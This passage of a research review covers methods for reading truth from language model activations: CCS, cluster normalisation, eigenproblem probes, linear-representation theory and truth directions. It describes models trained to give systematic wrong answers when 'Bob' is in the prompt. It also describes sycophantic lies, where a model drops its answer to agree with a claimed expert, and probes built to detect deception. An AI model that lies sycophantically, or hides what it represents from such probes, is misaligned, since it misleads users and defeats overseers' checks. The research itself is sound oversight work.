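Real data would rarely contain such an artificial feature, so Farquhar and colleagues next tested a character's opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The CCS probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

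Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, so these probes may not have represented her beliefs. Their next experiment prevented this shortcut by leaving her opinion out of the final question. Instead, the prompt's worked examples showed an anti-capitalist Alice who gave a wrong answer whenever a text was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers about companies, while still classifying other texts well. The PCA method mostly gave the correct answers.

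Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features in a model will behave like truth. One defence of CCS relies on this claim, because researchers could then list all such features and pick the right one. But representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could be consistent. A representation of what human observers believe would also satisfy the consistency rule, so the rule cannot exclude the human simulator.

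### Repairs to the method

Laurito and colleagues developed a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two versions in each pair and use these averages to sort the pairs into clusters. Truth should have little effect on the sorting, because every pair contains one true version and one false one. They then normalise each cluster separately. In the example above, this method would put the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs into different clusters and reduce all four scores to zero, so the probe could no longer use that direction.

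On the model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% and 85%. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and on three models they could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice.

The accuracy of CCS on common misconceptions rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. Cluster normalisation left this gap in place. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

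Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS picks the directions it does. They compared probes trained on Llama 2 with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term 81%, and the consistency term 60%. A probe can be confident only if the scores along its direction are far from zero, so the confidence term favors directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps explain why CCS behaves so much like PCA and why prominent distractions mislead it.

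Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with an eigenproblem, a calculation that produces a ranked list of perpendicular directions. If $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the scores of the two versions of pair $i$ along a direction of length 1, one form of their method ranks directions by

$$\sum_i \left[(s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 - (s_i^+)^2 - (s_i^-)^2\right] = 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

The best direction makes this sum as negative as possible. Scores of 3 and −3 contribute −18, while scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contribute only −0.02, although both pairs are perfectly consistent. The method was about as accurate as CCS and did not depend on random starting weights.

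The ranked list also helps when the pairs differ in more than truth. In the COPA dataset, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, it chooses whether someone is more likely to confront or smile at a man who cuts in front of them in a long line. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on COPA. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on the top-ranked direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction picked the correct answer 70% of the time. The calculation found two strong contrasts, but a person still had to work out what each one meant.

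Newer methods that don't use labels have similar trouble. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, along with CCS, on political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning and badly when it asked about correctness, because leaning was the more prominent feature. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

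Label-free methods cannot find a concept that the model does not associate with the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, a newer label-free method predicted this reader's choices no better than chance.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

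CCS was meant for models whose answers contradict what they represent as true, but Burns and colleagues had no such models to test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created some for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these quirky models, using eight language models and 12 datasets.

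In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's prompts. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers from a model that is behaving well. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

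The floor was an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the correct answers. The ceiling was an average of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
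| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All | 36% |

The labelled probe's AUROC was 0.79, so it could often detect the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. CCS did worse. Since it needs no labels, it can in principle train on questions that people can't answer, but training it on all the questions made it much worse. CCS was also sensitive to question format. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when all the questions had the same format and none when the format varied.

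One advantage of CCS was that it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. If a CCS probe worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked well on Bob's hard ones too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, and at later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a method that uses labels but shares this tendency.

The quirky models are an easier case than the vault because their errors came from a short additional round of training, and the correct answers concerned familiar things like sums and the locations of cities. The experiment therefore tested whether probes can recover a human concept when the model's output contradicts it, but not whether they can find one that the model represents in unfamiliar categories.

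### Naming directions afterwards

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from just a few of them. A person or a language model then names each direction after looking at the inputs that score highest on it. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 directions that experts had named in two language models and found only 235 different names. About 82% of the directions shared a name with at least one other, and 101 were named "plural nouns". Some repetition is expected, since a concept may appear at several layers. But the experts' notes show that some "plural nouns" directions responded mainly in algebra and others in scientific text, so the names were often coarser than the network's own distinctions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*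 (2026) adds that a name that fits well on one set of data may fail on another.

The directions in a sparse autoencoder can also suggest that a list of human concepts is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. Going deep underground brings the traveller closer to both, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. The two distances oppose each other, yet depth relates to both in the same way. The paper calls this kind of conflict "frustration", which occurs when the sign of the relation between two known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations to a third direction.

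Parisini and colleagues looked for frustration in a model that detects sarcastic headlines. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both tend to rise with the intensity of feeling. Frustration between the two was higher when the model's list of concepts left out intensity. A similar test on photographs of gulls and terns gave the same result. The evidence is thin, with p-values of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect appeared only when the team weighted directions by their influence on the task, not when they used ordinary angles between directions. The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing. In a real case, a high score would suggest that the list lacks a concept, but people would still have to work out which one.

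## Whether concepts are directions: theory, counterexamples and the case of truth

Linear probes, TCAV and contrast-consistent search all look for a concept along a single direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis would explain why they often find one. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current form in 2022, when they proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues describe how this claim later split into a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, that some are.

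Some of the earliest evidence came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In some of them, the list for "king" minus the list for "man" plus the list for "woman" comes close to the list for "queen". But how often this arithmetic worked depended heavily on the test. With one set of embeddings, GloVe, it gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger collection.

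### What "linear" can mean

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. In the subspace version, word pairs that differ only in the concept are all separated by the same direction, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts, for example turning English output into French.

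They proved how these versions connect at the end of a language model. There the model has a list of activations λ for the text so far and a list γ for each word that could come next. It scores a word by multiplying the matching components of the two lists and adding the results. The scores determine the probabilities, so that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot (\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

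The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activations, like a linear probe. If all male–female word pairs differ in the same direction, that direction can serve as the weights of a probe for gender. Unlike a trained probe, this probe would not learn to rely on signs that a text is in French if French texts were more often about men.

Changing the output requires a different vector, which comes from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French words more likely relative to English ones.

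Each concept therefore has one vector for reading it and another for changing it. Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call the causal inner product. An inner product combines two vectors into a number and determines which vectors count as perpendicular. Training does not determine which inner product to use. If someone doubles the first component of every word's list and halves the first component of λ, all the scores stay the same, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. The causal inner product is chosen so that concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. Park and colleagues proved that, given enough such concepts, it converts the vector for reading a concept into the vector for changing it.

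Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the problem extends beyond the last layer. A probe's weights and a steering vector have the same number of components, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Doubling one component of the activations doubles that component of the steering vector and halves the matching probe weight. Treating the two as the same object requires choosing an inner product.

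Park and colleagues' theorems apply only to the last layer, because they rely on activations determining word probabilities directly. Activations at earlier layers first pass through more non-linear processing. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover, and they list the reason for this as an open problem.

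*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an article on the same line of work, disputes the experimental evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, so almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The article applied the method of a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues to "joy" and "sadness" and found them nearly perpendicular, although they are opposites. Nonsense categories that grouped toasters with penguins produced the same geometry, as did untrained word vectors. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a network separates two human concepts, though this does not invalidate the theorems. The article adds that the theory needs concepts that pairs of single words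 can express, and it is unclear how to define truthfulness that way.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The best-known counterexample to the strong version is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the seven days in order around a circle. On an idealised circle, the days have these coordinates:

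| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. The second alone puts the days in the order Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Any other single direction also mixes days from opposite sides of the circle. Even a line with the days in order would place Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours.

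Each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, and the two together identify every day. The example therefore refutes the claim that every concept is one-dimensional, but the representation is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction. A linear probe can also detect a single day. For example, the weights (0.62, 0.78) give Tuesday a score of 1 and no other day more than 0.62. A researcher who tested the days one at a time could therefore find all seven without noticing that they form a cycle.

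Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations did. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a later study by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not use the circle to calculate.

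The gaps between days on the circle are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute, while a change of the same size in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not place activations in the gaps either. The circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states, and reading the gap after Monday as "Monday evening" would impose a human category on it. Continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

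Lee and colleagues also list other shapes. Some models represent numbers as a spiral when they add them, and some recurrent networks represent a word's position by the size of a vector rather than its direction.

How well linear methods work also depends on how often facts appear in the training data. One can test a relation such as "capital of" by looking for a single linear map that turns the activations for any country into those for its capital. This works well for countries and capitals but poorly for companies and their chief executives, although the models have learned both kinds of fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that such maps work better when the two items occur together more often in the training text. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites evidence that the model, the layer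 and the phrasing of the relation also affect how well they work. A linear method may therefore miss facts that the model has learned, especially those that were rare in its training data.

### Making the hypothesis testable

These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, which says only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept isn't one of those. Supporting examples are of little use too, since a direction for gender in one model is no evidence that another concept has a direction, or that gender will have one in a later model.

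They propose that every claim should fix the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. A feature is then linearly represented if there are weights W and a constant b such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell\big(W a(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here a(x) is the list of activations for input x at the chosen location, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, ℓ measures the error, and ε is the largest average error allowed over the data D. If ε is 1%, for example, "mine or yours" passes in the middle layers of the Othello network and "black or white" fails. Showing that the network uses the feature requires a separate test that changes the activations.

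This definition makes claims refutable, but it is too weak for ontology identification. It allows new weights for every dataset, so a network could meet it with ten unrelated directions for ten kinds of true statement. A direction matches the human concept of truth only if the same weights still work when the data change.

### A truth direction and its trouble with "not"

Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that true and false statements separate along a direction that carries over to new topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier truth probes failed on statements containing "not". To fix this, Bürger and colleagues proposed using two directions. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction. Along the polarity-dependent direction, true statements score higher than false ones when the statements are affirmative, but lower when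 they are negated.

| Statement | True? | General score | Polarity-dependent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | g | p |
| Paris is in Australia | no | −g | −p |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | g | −p |
| Paris is not in France | no | −g | p |

Both directions separate the first two statements equally well, so a probe trained only on those statements might add the two scores. If g is 1 and p is 3, the sum is −2 for the true negated statement and 2 for the false one, which is backwards, but if g is 3 and p is 1, the probe classifies both correctly. In this table, the polarity-dependent score is high exactly when the city and country belong together. That is also a human concept, but it differs from truth whenever a sentence contains "not".

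In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true from false statements of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

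A shift in the balance between the two directions explains the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction had the larger share. The two-dimensional description therefore seems to fit a stage in the model's processing. Near-perfect accuracy at layer 4 wrongly suggested that the human concept had been found, and only a transfer test revealed the error.

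### More reasoning steps

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check. Some required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and others involved arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | Simple, negated and combined facts | 0.96 |
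| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 |

The first result is impressive because sums and geography have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false. Transfer failed once the model had to keep track of intermediate results. For counting, this happened with lists of three cities. With two, the model can just check whether both are in the country.

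A probe could score low on hard statements because the model has not worked out whether they are true, so there is no judgement for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. But it cannot fully explain the counting result, because the score of 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about correctness that the transferred probe missed. Harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the low scores.

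Asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question were almost perpendicular. With such questions, the one-step arithmetic probe's average AUROC on facts rose to 1.0. Perhaps the model represents correctness more generally when the task requires assessing it, so a probe trained on statements without a question could miss that representation.

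### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on statements that are true for different reasons. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", for example, is a fictional truth. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. This is better evidence for a broad concept of truth than transfer between topics, because a probe that only detected facts about the real world should fail on fictional truths.

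The same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert, even if the original answer was wrong. People also distinguish honesty from correctness, so some failure to transfer is compatible with the model having a human-like concept of truth. The low score is still a problem for anyone hoping to use a truth probe as a lie detector.

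In another test, researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labelled true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked the expectation near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each. They conclude that general directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on a single kind of data often fails to find the general ones. However, a direction that also works when true statements count as lies cannot represent literal truth. It might represent something closer to honesty in context or, as Ying and colleagues note, it might be a sum of several specialised directions that each work on one kind of data.

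In one study, ordinary angles between probes poorly predicted transfer. Activations vary along relatively few directions, and probe weights along the others barely affect the scores, so two probes that look perpendicular may classify statements in much the same way. A similarity measure that accounts for how activations vary explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

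Sycophancy seems to grow more distinct from other falsehoods when developers train a language model to be a chat assistant. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. How well a direction matches a human concept can thus change as a model is developed, so a probe that worked on one version needs retesting on the next.

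### Steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses truth directions by adding them to its activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. Specialised directions raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds by about 5%, while a general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%.

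These effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answers. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, which has little to do with factual recall, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. So although the experiment shows that a direction can separate true from false statements of many kinds without being one the model uses to answer correctly, it does not show that the model lacks a general concept of truth.

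How researchers calculate a direction also affects how well it detects and steers behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared trained linear probes with the difference between the average activations of two classes. The trained probe was better at detecting deception and the difference of averages was better at steering it, while the reverse held for sycophancy. This fits the argument of Yao and colleagues that reading and changing a concept involve different objects. It also means that a failure to steer with a probe's weights is only weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

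Some behaviours are hard to steer. Braun (2025) tested 36 behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. This similarity is roughly the condition in the subspace version of the hypothesis, so researchers can check in advance whether one direction is likely to be a good approximation.

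### Tests on newer models

Few studies have tested truth probes on recent models. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook-style answers to medical exam questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the newest being Gemma 3 4B from 2025. They then changed one thing at a time. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new medical specialties, and by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions as clinical notes, patient questions or casual messages. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of medical questions, and differences in question format did not explain the larger drop. The probes had apparently learned something about the original collection as well as about medical truth.

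The 70B model that Ying and colleagues used dates from 2024, and all the models in these tests are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. More capable models might represent truth in a more unified way, or might complete several reasoning steps before the layer that a probe reads. They might also have more categories that match no human label, which tests built from human-labelled statements would not detect.
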